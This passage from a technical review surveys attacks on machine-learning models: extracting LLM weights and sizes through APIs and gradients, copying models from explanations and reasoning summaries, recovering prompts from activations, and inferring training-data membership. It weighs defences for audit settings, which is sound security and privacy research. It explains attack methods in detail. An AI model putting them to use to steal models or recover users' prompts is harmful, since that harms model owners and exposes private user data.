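Later work has tried to recover more from the last layer, or to work with less access. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the fact that most models rescale the final vector to a fixed length before the last step. Such vectors lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a many-dimensional ellipse. Fitting the ellipse would determine the last layer up to a rotation, leaving much less ambiguity than the 2024 attack did.

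The method worked well on a model with one million weights and vectors of 64 numbers, but it scales badly. The number of outputs needed grows with d², the price with roughly d³ and the computing time with d⁶. At September 2025 prices, collecting the outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipse for the 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years. The three researchers see this difficulty as useful, because a trusted third party who knew the ellipse could confirm that an output came from a particular model. They also noted that OpenAI was by then the only major provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

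Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assume a service that returns only the log-probability of each token it picks. They send strings of unusual characters, which make a wide range of next tokens plausible, and sample each prompt up to a million times. Tokens that turn up for many of the prompts give them a table of scores, from which they estimate d much as Carlini and colleagues did. They then time the model's response to long prompts. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers, the time is approximately

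T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

They fit α and β on open models, insert their estimate of d and solve for L.

On 32 open models, the estimates of d were off by 23% on average and exact in four cases. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about half. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times the cost of the 2024 method. At a dollar per million tokens, it would cost $400,000 to get a rough estimate of a model's dimensions. The providers' changes made this kind of attack far more expensive but did not prevent it.

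In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added noise to the output scores of a toy model with d = 64. Errors in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, but even noise as large as the scores themselves did not hide the value of d.

None of these attacks gets past the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do so, and Khilar argues that this is partly because outputs don't reveal some of the weights. If the inputs to a layer vary in only some directions, the weights for the other directions have no effect on any output. The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) pose the same problem because they lie in a single direction. In Khilar's toy model, the inputs varied in 8 of 64 directions, and 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without altering any output. Real models may have far fewer such weights, given that GPT-2 Small uses 757 of its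 768 final dimensions. An attacker who only wanted a working copy also wouldn't need weights that never affect the outputs.

An attacker can recover all the weights of a small network with a simple enough architecture, even if the service returns only its top answer. The first such attack, in 2024, needed exponentially more computation as networks grew, according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports a way to avoid the exponential step. These methods apply to networks built from fully connected layers, and Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why such attacks don't carry over to large language models. The attacks depend on making tiny changes to numerical inputs, but language models take tokens. The attacks also don't handle attention, and they have only worked on far smaller networks.

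### What gradients give away

A gradient can reveal weights much faster than an output can. The relevant gradient here is the derivative of the output with respect to the input. It underlies saliency maps, which explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting the pixels that most affected it. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w itself:

∇f(x) = w

One query therefore reveals the entire model. An attacker who could see only the outputs would need as many queries as w has entries.

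Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

A unit is active when Aᵢ·x is positive. The gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active units, so it stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off. Suppose the network has two units, with w₁A₁ = (2, 0) and w₂A₂ = (3, 4). The gradient is (5, 4) where both units are active and (2, 0) where only the first is. The difference is (3, 4), which is the second unit's contribution, w₂A₂.

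The attack works in two stages:

1. It picks a random line through the space of inputs and searches for places where the gradient changes, halving the interval each time. Every change gives one wᵢAᵢ, though possibly with the wrong sign.
2. It solves a set of linear equations, using the network's outputs at chosen points, to find the signs.

Each search takes about log h steps, so h units require about h log h queries. The proof assumes that the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues also show that the attack uses close to the fewest queries possible. With d inputs, the network has dh + h weights, and each gradient contains d numbers, so any attack needs at least roughly h queries.

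They then tested a simpler method on larger networks, training a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. For a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained only on predictions needed 1,000 queries. Part of the advantage is that a gradient for a 28 × 28 image contains 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Gradients helped less with more complex models, reducing the number of queries about tenfold for two larger image classifiers. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered images, a common way to make saliency maps clearer, gave practically no protection.

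In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) conclude that a service that hides its weights but returns gradients can be nearly as informative as open weights. They object to calling such a service black-box. Their warning matters for auditors who want gradients to search for dangerous prompts, but the proof does not extend to transformers. The earlier model has 64 billion weights, and the gradient for one token's vector has 8,192 numbers, so by Milli's counting argument an attacker would need at least about 7.9 million such gradients. A prompt of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 of them, so the minimum is around 7,900 prompts. A practical attack, if one exists, might need many more.

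### How many tokens would equal the weights?

A similar count can compare activations with summaries. Take a model with one trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 terabyte in total. It has 100 layers and a residual stream 10,000 numbers wide, with two bytes per activation. The activations for one token come to

100 × 10,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 bytes, or 2 MB

Suppose a feature list names 100 active features in each layer, and each takes 28 bits: 20 to identify it among about a million features and 8 for its strength. The list for one token then takes

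100 × 100 × 28 = 280,000 bits, or 35 kB

A description of 100 words takes about 600 bytes. Dividing 1 terabyte by each size gives the number of tokens at which the disclosures would equal the weights in size. The last column shows the total for an audit of 1,000 transcripts with 10,000 tokens each.

| Shared for each token | Size per token | Tokens to equal the weights | Total for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
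| All residual-stream activations | 2 MB | 500,000 | 20 TB |
| Feature list | 35 kB | 29 million | 350 GB |
| 100-word description | 600 bytes | 1.7 billion | 6 GB |

The audit's activations would be 20 times the size of the weights, and its feature lists about a third of the weights' size. Descriptions of every token would total 0.6% of the weights' size, and one description per transcript would total 600 kB.

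These figures set an upper limit on what can leak. A k-bit file has at most 2ᵏ possible values, so it can't identify one set of weights among more than 2ᵏ possibilities. If the weights are incompressible and the attacker knows nothing about them beforehand, 6 GB of descriptions can't contain a complete copy. The actual leak should be much smaller, because most of the words in a description concern the prompt. Only someone who deliberately encoded weights in the descriptions could approach the limit, which is one reason to cap the data that may leave a secure enclave.

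Passing the limit does not mean that the weights have leaked, because the data can be redundant. Activations from 500,000 copies of the same prompt contain no more information than those from one copy. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a vector of two-byte scores takes 200 kB per token, but once someone knows the last layer, 10,000 of the scores determine the rest.

It is harder to judge whether weights can be rebuilt from feature lists. Anyone who also has the autoencoder's feature directions can turn a list back into an approximate activation vector, and could then try to solve for the weights. Reconstruction errors would hinder this, and because they are not purely random, collecting more tokens would not fully average them out.

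The count also doesn't show how little information is enough to do harm. It applies to an exact copy, but a competitor might settle for a model that behaves similarly, and could get part of the way there by training on the original's answers or explanations. An attacker may also start with an open model much like the closed one and need only the differences. Some secrets are very small. For example, the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish, fits in two bytes.

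## Do published explanations make a model easier to copy?

A competitor that wants a working product doesn't need the original weights. It can send the model many inputs, record the answers and train another model to reproduce them. Researchers call both recovering weights and training such an imitation "model extraction." Recovered weights have to match the originals, but an imitation only has to behave like the original model. This is usually measured by agreement, the share of new inputs on which the two models give the same answer.

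Explanations can help an imitator because they contain more information than answers alone. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans to anyone with an income below $30,000. If it refuses an applicant with an income of $22,000, an outsider learns only that the limit is higher than that. An outsider who knew the limit was between zero and $64,000 could halve the range with each query and locate the limit to within $1,000 in six queries. If the bank adds that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of $30,000, one query is enough. Researchers use the term "counterfactual" for this kind of explanation, which gives a nearby input that would have reversed the decision.

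### What an explanation adds

In their review of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as the attacker's success with the explanation minus the success without it:

Δ = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q)

Here M is a measure of success such as agreement, o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows and Q is the number of queries. If an attacker reaches 93% agreement with explanations and 90% without them, Δ is 3 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the rest of the attack stays the same. Many studies also change the attacker's method, so their results overstate or understate what the explanation contributed.

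The review identifies five ways in which an attacker can get an explanation:

- The service returns it along with the answer.
- The attacker works it out from the model's answers, often with the help of an imitation. Switching off the service's explanations doesn't prevent this.
- The service produces it for another customer, and the attacker steals it or receives it from someone.
- The attacker has privileged access of the kind that developers use for training and debugging.
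- The owner publishes an explanation of the whole model, such as a simpler model that approximates it. Limits on queries no longer apply after that.

Thirteen of the 25 studies concern extraction. Gradients brought some of the largest reductions in queries, as Milli's theorem for small networks would suggest. One team used them to copy a classifier of small photographs, reaching 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack without gradients needed 20 million. Here too, part of the reduction comes from the size of each gradient, and both attacks used enough queries for a service to notice.

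Attacks using counterfactuals needed far fewer queries. On a model trained on the Adult dataset of census records, one attack produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features were related. Even without that knowledge, the counterfactual attack could do better than a conventional one that had eight times as many answers and full knowledge of the data. Offering several different counterfactuals gives a refused applicant more options, but it also helped the attackers. A later attack recovered exact working copies of decision trees and random forests when the service returned the nearest counterfactual within a chosen region.

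Explanations can also serve as extra training material. In another study, researchers trained imitations of image classifiers to match the originals' explanations as well as their answers. This raised accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points, depending on the images.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers of images or tabular data. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature attacks on explanations of text or language models. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and added that an explanation may disclose proprietary information directly, even if nobody uses it to train a copy.

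### Information that the attacker already has

An attacker may use an explanation in a successful attack without learning anything about the model from it. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of the explanations helped in Autolycus, an earlier attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday. Autolycus starts from a few examples and repeatedly changes the features that an explanation ranks as most important. It uses two common explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. LIME also assigns weights, but to ranges of feature values, such as "age between 37 and 48".

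Magara and colleagues tested 30 combinations of dataset and classifier. Compared with choosing features at random, using SHAP's ranking lowered agreement by an average of only 0.16 percentage points, and using LIME's lowered it by 0.64. Using the edges of LIME's ranges as starting points for new queries raised agreement by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points for one crop classifier.

However, LIME takes those edges from a background dataset rather than from the model, and by default places them at the quartiles. If a quarter of the people in the data are under 28, half are under 37 and three quarters are under 48, the edges for age will be 28, 37 and 48, whatever the model does with age. An attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same edges. In the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped, the attacker's own edges worked better than the service's by an average of 0.7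 points. On the crop data, one example of each crop was enough to reproduce the 41-point gain.

The service's edges did have an advantage, averaging 5.4 points, when the attacker had examples of only a few classes (6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits in a handwriting dataset).

The researchers then built Cutpurse, an attack that requests no explanations. On datasets with continuous features, it scored 16.3 points higher in agreement than Autolycus without the edges and 7.0 points higher than Autolycus with them. On datasets with only categorical features, it did slightly worse than Autolycus.

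The same 41-point gain can therefore count as a large leak or as none, depending on how well the attacker in the comparison uses the data in K. Withholding the edges would deprive a company's customers of information and barely slow a competent imitator. The result covers default LIME and SHAP explanations of simple classifiers, and attackers who see the model's probabilities and know its type. It doesn't extend to gradients, which depend directly on the model's weights.

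### Faithful explanations that disclose less

Some explanations do come from the model, and a lender may be legally required to give them. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) tried to make such explanations faithful while revealing little more than the decision. Their method, Faithful Defense, works for models that consist of rules. Such a model refuses a loan if the applicant meets all the conditions of at least one rule.

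Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. If the lender gives that rule as the explanation, an imitator learns the decision for everyone it covers. The lender could instead tell a young applicant that the reason was an income below $5,000 and an age of 20 or under. This is still true of the model, because it refuses everyone who meets both conditions. In general, Zhong and colleagues call an explanation e faithful if it includes every condition of a rule r that the applicant meets:

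r ⊆ e

The lender can add other conditions that the applicant meets, up to a chosen number, and the method picks the ones that leave the explanation covering the fewest people in the company's data. Suppose 1,000 people have incomes below $5,000. Of these, 300 are 20 or under, 250 have savings below $5,000 and 100 are in both groups. A simple version of the method adds the savings condition first because it excludes the most people, 750. It then adds the age condition, which excludes another 150. The explanation now reveals the decision for 100 people instead of 1,000. Choosing one condition at a time isn't always optimal, but it always excludes at least 63% as many people as the best choice would. If an earlier explanation fits a new applicant, the lender repeats it and reveals nothing new.

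Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets against attackers with 2,000 queries each. On two of them, the attackers' copies generally made more errors than when the lender disclosed the original rules, and sometimes about as many as when it gave no explanation. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset. With one way of choosing queries, copies made from these explanations were sometimes slightly better than those made from LIME's after the first 1,000 queries. The researchers attribute this to faithfulness, since an attacker can put a true rule straight into the copy, whereas LIME's rules were wrong for 3% to 20% of the people the model would accept.

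The method's definition of faithfulness is weaker than it may appear. The young applicant could reasonably conclude that turning 21 would help, though age plays no part in the rule. An auditor checking for age discrimination could make the same mistake. Zhong and colleagues reply in effect that the lender could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and one for everyone older without changing any decision. That makes the explanation true but doesn't help a reader see which conditions matter. The method also requires a model with exact rules, and nobody has such rules for a large language model.

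### Rebuilding a model from 200 words

Faithful Defense explains one decision at a time, but a description of a whole model can reveal enough to rebuild it, at least if the model is small. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write small transformers by setting their weights in code, with no training. The transformers were built for thirteen tasks with exact answers, such as multiplying or sorting numbers, and four language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

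Opus then described the best model for each task in at most 200 words. A new session of Opus received only the description and the task, and rebuilt the model. The researchers repeated this twice per task. On all 13 exact tasks, the rebuilt models answered every hidden test question correctly. On the language tasks, they lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average.

The model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how a few words can be enough. It repeatedly replaces a pair (A, B) with

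(|A − B|, min(A, B))

which has the same greatest common divisor. Starting from (12, 8), it gets (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and then (4, 0), so the answer is 4. One step needs only three neurons, which can compute max(A − B, 0), max(B − A, 0) and max(A, 0). The first two add up to |A − B|, and the third minus the first is min(A, B). The model repeats the step 1,000 times. Anyone who knows this can write a working version.

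A capable language model can already find a common divisor, so perfect accuracy alone doesn't show that the descriptions were useful. Mehta and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they gave Opus the task without the description.

| Compared with the original model | Rebuilt with the description | Rebuilt without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, exact tasks | 1.74 times as many | 2,043 times as many |
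| Correlation of predictions, language tasks | 0.74 | 0.51 |

On the exact tasks, copies made with the description were almost the same size as the original, while those made without it were about a thousand times larger. For an original with 166 parameters, the median for the smallest accurate models, that would mean about 290 parameters with the description and 340,000 without it. On the language tasks, the description brought the predictions closer to the original's, but a correlation of 0.74 still leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. This is probably partly because the best model for judging sentiment contained 1,515 word patterns, far too many to list in 200 words.

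A summary that lets people rebuild a model exactly is fully faithful, and it also reveals the whole model. So the owner of the common-divisor model could not publish its description and keep the model secret.

Large trained models may be different for several reasons, though the experiment didn't test any of them. The first is size. At two bytes each, 166 parameters take up 332 bytes, less than the roughly 1,200 bytes in a 200-word description. The model with 64 billion weights in the earlier example takes up 128 gigabytes, about 100 million times as much as the description. Mehta and colleagues also told Opus to prefer structures that people could understand, while ordinary training doesn't favor them. Finally, Opus wrote, described and rebuilt the models, so a description could rely on knowledge that the reader was certain to share. The name of a known algorithm can replace a page of instructions,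 but what a trained model has learned may have no name.

The researchers got a similar result with a larger program that predicts activity in the visual cortex from the image a person is looking at. The original had 865 lines of code, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.488 with the recorded activity. Versions rebuilt from a 185-word summary reached 0.451. But in both cases the researchers fitted the last step to brain recordings, so the rebuilt versions didn't have to get everything from the summary. A competitor might be able to do something similar by combining a rough description of a language model with its own training data.

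### Published replacement models

A company could publish a replacement model, which uses transcoders in place of the feed-forward steps, to let outsiders trace features on any prompt. This would fall under the fifth route in the review by Oksuz and colleagues. The only study they place there tested what a published explanation revealed about training data, and none of the extraction studies examined this route. What follows is therefore inference from how replacement models work.

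The replacement models that Ameisen and colleagues built keep the original attention steps. Running one requires the original attention weights, as well as the embedding and output matrices. In the standard design, attention accounts for about 4 × 8,192² of the 12 × 8,192² weights in each layer of the earlier example. A company that published a complete replacement model would therefore reveal the exact values of about a third of each layer's weights, along with an imitation of the rest.

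The company could publish the transcoders alone, but they are large. A single-layer transcoder with a million features stores an input direction and an output direction for each feature, each 8,192 numbers long. That makes about 16.4 billion numbers, roughly 30 times the number of weights in the feed-forward step it imitates. Short descriptions are relatively safe because their size limits what they can leak, but a transcoder is too large for that limit to offer any protection. An attacker could also run the transcoders as often as necessary without the company seeing any queries.

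The main protection against copying would be the replacement's inaccuracy. An uncorrected replacement like the one for the 18-layer research model would make a poor product, but a competitor could train it further on the original's answers. Making the replacement more accurate would help auditors, but it would also give the competitor a better starting point.

### Shortened reasoning

The most direct tests on language models concern their written reasoning. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. This is text rather than a record of activations, but companies often keep it secret because competitors can train on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users a summary and hide the full text.

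Access to a model's full reasoning makes it easier to imitate. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares small models trained on a larger model's full reasoning with ones trained only on its final answers. On school maths problems, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 57.7% after training on the reasoning and 5.2% after training on the answers alone. Part of this gap may be due to harm from the answer-only training, which can make a model worse than it was before.

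Hiding the reasoning deprives ordinary users of information that would help them check and learn from an answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewording the reasoning instead, so that people can still follow it but models learn less from it. Rewording lowered the score of a student model with 32 billion weights from 54.2% to 46.9% on a mathematics competition, but the reworded reasoning was still useful for training an imitator.

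Summaries may not offer much more protection. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which returns answers and summaries. Training other models directly on these made those models worse. The researchers then used the answers and summaries to generate new reasoning text, and trained on that. The table gives the resulting scores on 500 competition mathematics problems.

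| What the student learned from | Qwen, 7 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 42.1% |
| Answers | 68.4% | 13.0% |
| Summaries and answers | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Reasoning generated from answers | 71.8% | 47.2% |
| Reasoning generated from summaries and answers | 76.0% | 52.4% |
| Public reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 | 72.2% | 59.6% |

Based on the fourth and fifth rows, the summaries added an estimated 4.2 percentage points to Qwen's score and 5.2 to Llama's. The answers alone accounted for much of Llama's improvement, so withholding the summaries would have removed only part of the benefit. The students were also far from copies of GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 91.4%. Llama learned more from the public reasoning of R1, a model about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini that anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to matter most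 when the closed model is much stronger than any open model the imitator can use.

Hiding the original reasoning made some difference in their experiments. With R1 as the target, they could compare its real reasoning with reasoning they had generated with the help of a much weaker model. On a harder set of science and mathematics questions, Qwen scored 43.7% with the real reasoning and 36.3% with the generated reasoning.

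An imitator can close this sort of gap by training the student further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to make its successful attempts more likely. In a test with open models, a student taught from summaries started behind one taught from the full reasoning but had essentially caught up on the harder problems by the end. The researchers also found similar final performance when they compared summaries with full reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

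Javaheri and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different defence, which alters a model's reasoning to make it less useful for training. It lowered the student's scores at first, but the difference almost disappeared after reinforcement learning, unless the alterations were so strong that they ruined the original model's performance. Tests that stop after the first stage of training can therefore make a defence look better than it is. The gains from reworded reasoning may be overstated for the same reason, although the researchers didn't test that method.

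Javaheri and colleagues used student models with at most 3 billion weights and tested them only on mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Reinforcement learning may help less in subjects without such checks. They still think summaries are worth using, because summaries make imitators do extra work and can keep memorised passwords out of view. Leaving out more of the reasoning would protect the model better, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps that an imitator does.

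In both studies, the generated reasoning had to be good teaching material, but it didn't have to match what the model had written. An unfaithful summary can therefore still help an imitator, so a company can't assume that less accurate explanations are safer.

None of these experiments trained students on feature lists or descriptions of activations. The results on image classifiers suggest that a feature list could be useful as an extra training target, but a language model's features may be harder for a student with a different architecture to imitate. Descriptions from a verbalizer would probably be less useful than written reasoning for copying a skill, because they tend to give broad themes rather than the steps of a solution.

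## What can summaries reveal about users and training data?

Copying a model harms its owner. Information about the model's internals can also harm the user whose prompt produced the activations, or someone whose personal records, such as an email or a medical letter, were in the training data.

The risk to users depends on who wrote the prompts. An auditor who sends only their own test questions learns nothing new by recovering them from the activations. But if a company releases activations from real conversations, others may be able to recover the conversations. An evaluator who publishes activations from secret test questions may reveal those questions in the same way.

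### Recovering a prompt from activations

Several steps in a transformer discard information. Softmax, for instance, returns the same probabilities if every score rises by 5. Two different prompts might therefore seem likely to end in the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost never do. For two prompts s and s′, they write r(s; θ) for the last token's final vector in a model with weights θ, and study the squared distance

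h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide where h is zero. h is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in it, because of the kind of smooth functions that make up a transformer. For example, w₁ − w₂ is zero only along a line, and a random point in the plane has no chance of landing on that line. The researchers show that h isn't zero for all weights by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They also prove that ordinary training from a random start doesn't move a model into the thin set.

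The theorem treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them, so some very long prompts must share a final vector. For example, a vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible values, fewer than the number of possible 7,900-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000. In practice, Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared vectors in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem to output probabilities, so a complete list of those can also identify the prompt.

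Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, requires the model's weights and one layer's vector for every token. It relies on the fact that attention looks only backwards, so each vector depends on its own token and the ones before it:

1. Run the model on possible first tokens until one produces the first saved vector.
2. Keep that token and try possible second tokens after it, until one produces the second vector.
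3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

If "The keys to the cabinet" is five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, recovering it one token at a time takes at most 500,000 trials, although there are 10²⁵ possible five-token prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

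Small errors in the vectors don't prevent recovery. If the two closest candidates produce vectors 0.6 apart, the algorithm still identifies the right one as long as the error is below 0.3.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a slower method on GPT-2's last layer. At its best settings, the method recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Most failures involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. An attacker can detect a failure without seeing the original prompt, because a wrong token produces vectors that no longer match the saved ones.

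### Attacks without the weights

An outside auditor might have a model's activations but not its weights. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider this case in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, with the example of an auditor who secretly keeps the activations. Their attacker sends other texts to the target model, collects the activations and trains a translation model to turn them back into text. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this recovered 61% of short prompts exactly when the prompts were similar to the translation model's training texts.

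For longer prompts, Dong and colleagues report an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the attack scored up to 91 on long mental-health questions but 60 on programming questions, which were less like the attacker's training texts.

An attacker who has the weights can recover a prompt from its activations without needing similar texts. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that older methods fail on long prompts largely because language models are strongly nonlinear. Dong and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting artificial input vectors until the vectors produced the target activations, then looking up the nearest tokens. They recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of a Llama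 model with an F1 score of 86.9.

The method designed for deep layers became less accurate with depth. In a 32-layer model, it exactly recovered 48% of short prompts from layer 8, 32% from layer 16, 27% from layer 24 and 4% from the last layer. The decline probably reflects the method's limits more than a loss of information, since SIPIT took only slightly longer on GPT-2's last layer than on its first.

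Dong and colleagues also altered the activations to hide the prompt. When they set at least 70% of the entries to zero, the model did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, but the recovered text still had a similarity score above 70 out of 100. Adding random noise gave no better trade-off between hiding the prompt and preserving the model's accuracy. In these experiments, the model continued its computation from the altered activations. A company could instead add noise only to the copy it gives an auditor, which would leave customers' answers unchanged. This would make the audit less accurate, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

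The legal position is unsettled. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns training data and say that anyone who stores activations from a user's prompt should have the same duties as someone who stores the prompt.

### What might survive in a summary

Nobody appears to have measured how much of a prompt an attacker can recover from a language model's feature lists or from a verbalizer's descriptions. Feature lists are large enough to contain the prompt. Identifying one token among 100,000 takes 17 bits, and the list in the earlier calculation has 280,000 bits per token. Someone with the model and the feature dictionary could try to adapt SIPIT by comparing feature lists instead of vectors. This would work unless different tokens often produced the same list.

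Two related experiments suggest that shortening a list of active features may not protect privacy much. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) describes attempts to reconstruct images from only the largest activations of an image model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, reconstructions scored 0.435 with the positions and values of those activations, and 0.428 with the positions alone. When the researchers put the values at random positions, the score fell to 0.145. A company that published the names of active features but withheld their strengths might therefore protect very little.

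*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) rebuilt activations from parts of a transcoder's feature list. A group of about 78 features gave a lower reconstruction error than a separate group of 948, so a heavily pruned list can still be informative. However, this error doesn't show whether anyone could recover the words from the activations.

Descriptions from a verbalizer are less exact, but anyone can read them. Activation oracles are trained in large part to recover nearby words, and natural language autoencoders sometimes quote the prompt. Even a description limited to broad themes could reveal that a user asked about an HIV test. Removing names and quotations won't help if the theme is private and the reader knows whose conversation it was.

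### When a report reaches someone else

Model inversion means reconstructing all or part of a private record. The record may come from the training data, or it may be the input that a user asked the model to explain. In their review of attacks through explanations, Oksuz and colleagues stress that the attacker may be neither the person who requested the explanation nor the person it describes. For instance, a bank might send a customer a report on a loan decision, and the customer might share it or a thief might steal it.

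A simple model shows how the attack works. Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum of an applicant's details. The exact SHAP value for detail i, its share of the credit for the score, is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the applicant's value and x̄ᵢ the average value. An attacker requests reports for two invented applicants with incomes of $40,000 and $60,000, and learns that income contributed −20 points to one score and +20 to the other. The weight is therefore 2 points per $1,000, and the average income is $50,000. If a stolen report then gives income a contribution of −40 points, the customer earns $30,000.

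Toma and Kikuchi, whose work the review covers, proved that this kind of recovery is exact for linear regression with exact SHAP values. Commercial services use more complex models and approximate values. But Luo and others used their own queries to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then carried out a similar attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They were generally better at recovering the details that most affected the model's output. The attack works even if the customer's record isn't in the training data, so protecting that data doesn't stop it.

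A report can also disclose details that the model never received. Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race or sex better from explanations than from predictions alone. The inference worked even after they removed the attribute from the model's inputs and training data, because other details were correlated with it.

### Was a person's record in the training data?

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the data came from patients at an addiction clinic. Membership inference attacks look for signs that a model processes records it was trained on differently from other records.

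Explanations can make these signs easier to see. In an attack by Liu and others, the attacker hides the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and records how the model's confidence changes. When the attack was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members in one test. At those rates, it would flag 22 to 37 of 1,000 members and about one of 1,000 non-members. It would miss most members, but the images it flagged would usually be members. If only one candidate in 1,000 were a member, however, most flagged images would be non-members.

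Liu's group found that hiding parts of the image without using an explanation also worked much better than older attacks, so the explanations don't account for all of the improvement. Results also vary between data sets. Pawelczyk and others tried to identify members of the training data using the distance between a person's record and the counterfactual that would reverse the decision. On one set of credit data, they identified 5.1% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, but several tests on other data were close to guessing.

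Naretto and others found that a simpler replacement model, published to explain the original, could reveal more than the original did about which records were in the training data. Nearly all this evidence comes from image and tabular data, as it does for the attacks that copy models.

The example texts that researchers show beside a feature pose a more direct risk, because if they come from the training data, readers can see part of that data without needing an attack. Allana and colleagues warn that explanations containing real records can breach privacy, and they cite an attack that reconstructed a complete training set. A rare feature's most strongly activating examples may be particularly revealing, because they could all come from documents about one person. A company can avoid exposing private training records by using public text, as OpenAI did for its feature viewer.

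### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. Let A be a random procedure, such as training with added noise, and let D and D′ be data sets that differ in one record. A is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The definition also limits membership inference, because the share of members that an attack finds can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags, plus δ. With ε = 1, a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, an attack can find at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 100, the multiplier is about 10⁴³, so the formal guarantee gives practically no protection.

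The usual method of private training limits the length of each record's gradient and adds noise before updating the weights. *TIER* (Sharma, Fok and Thing, 2026) compares this method at ε = 100 with two other defences for image classifiers. MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores. TIER, the paper's own method, trains the model to respond more evenly when important pixels disappear. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. An attacker who guessed would score 50%.

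| Defence | Model's accuracy | Attack's accuracy with seven explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 79–87% |
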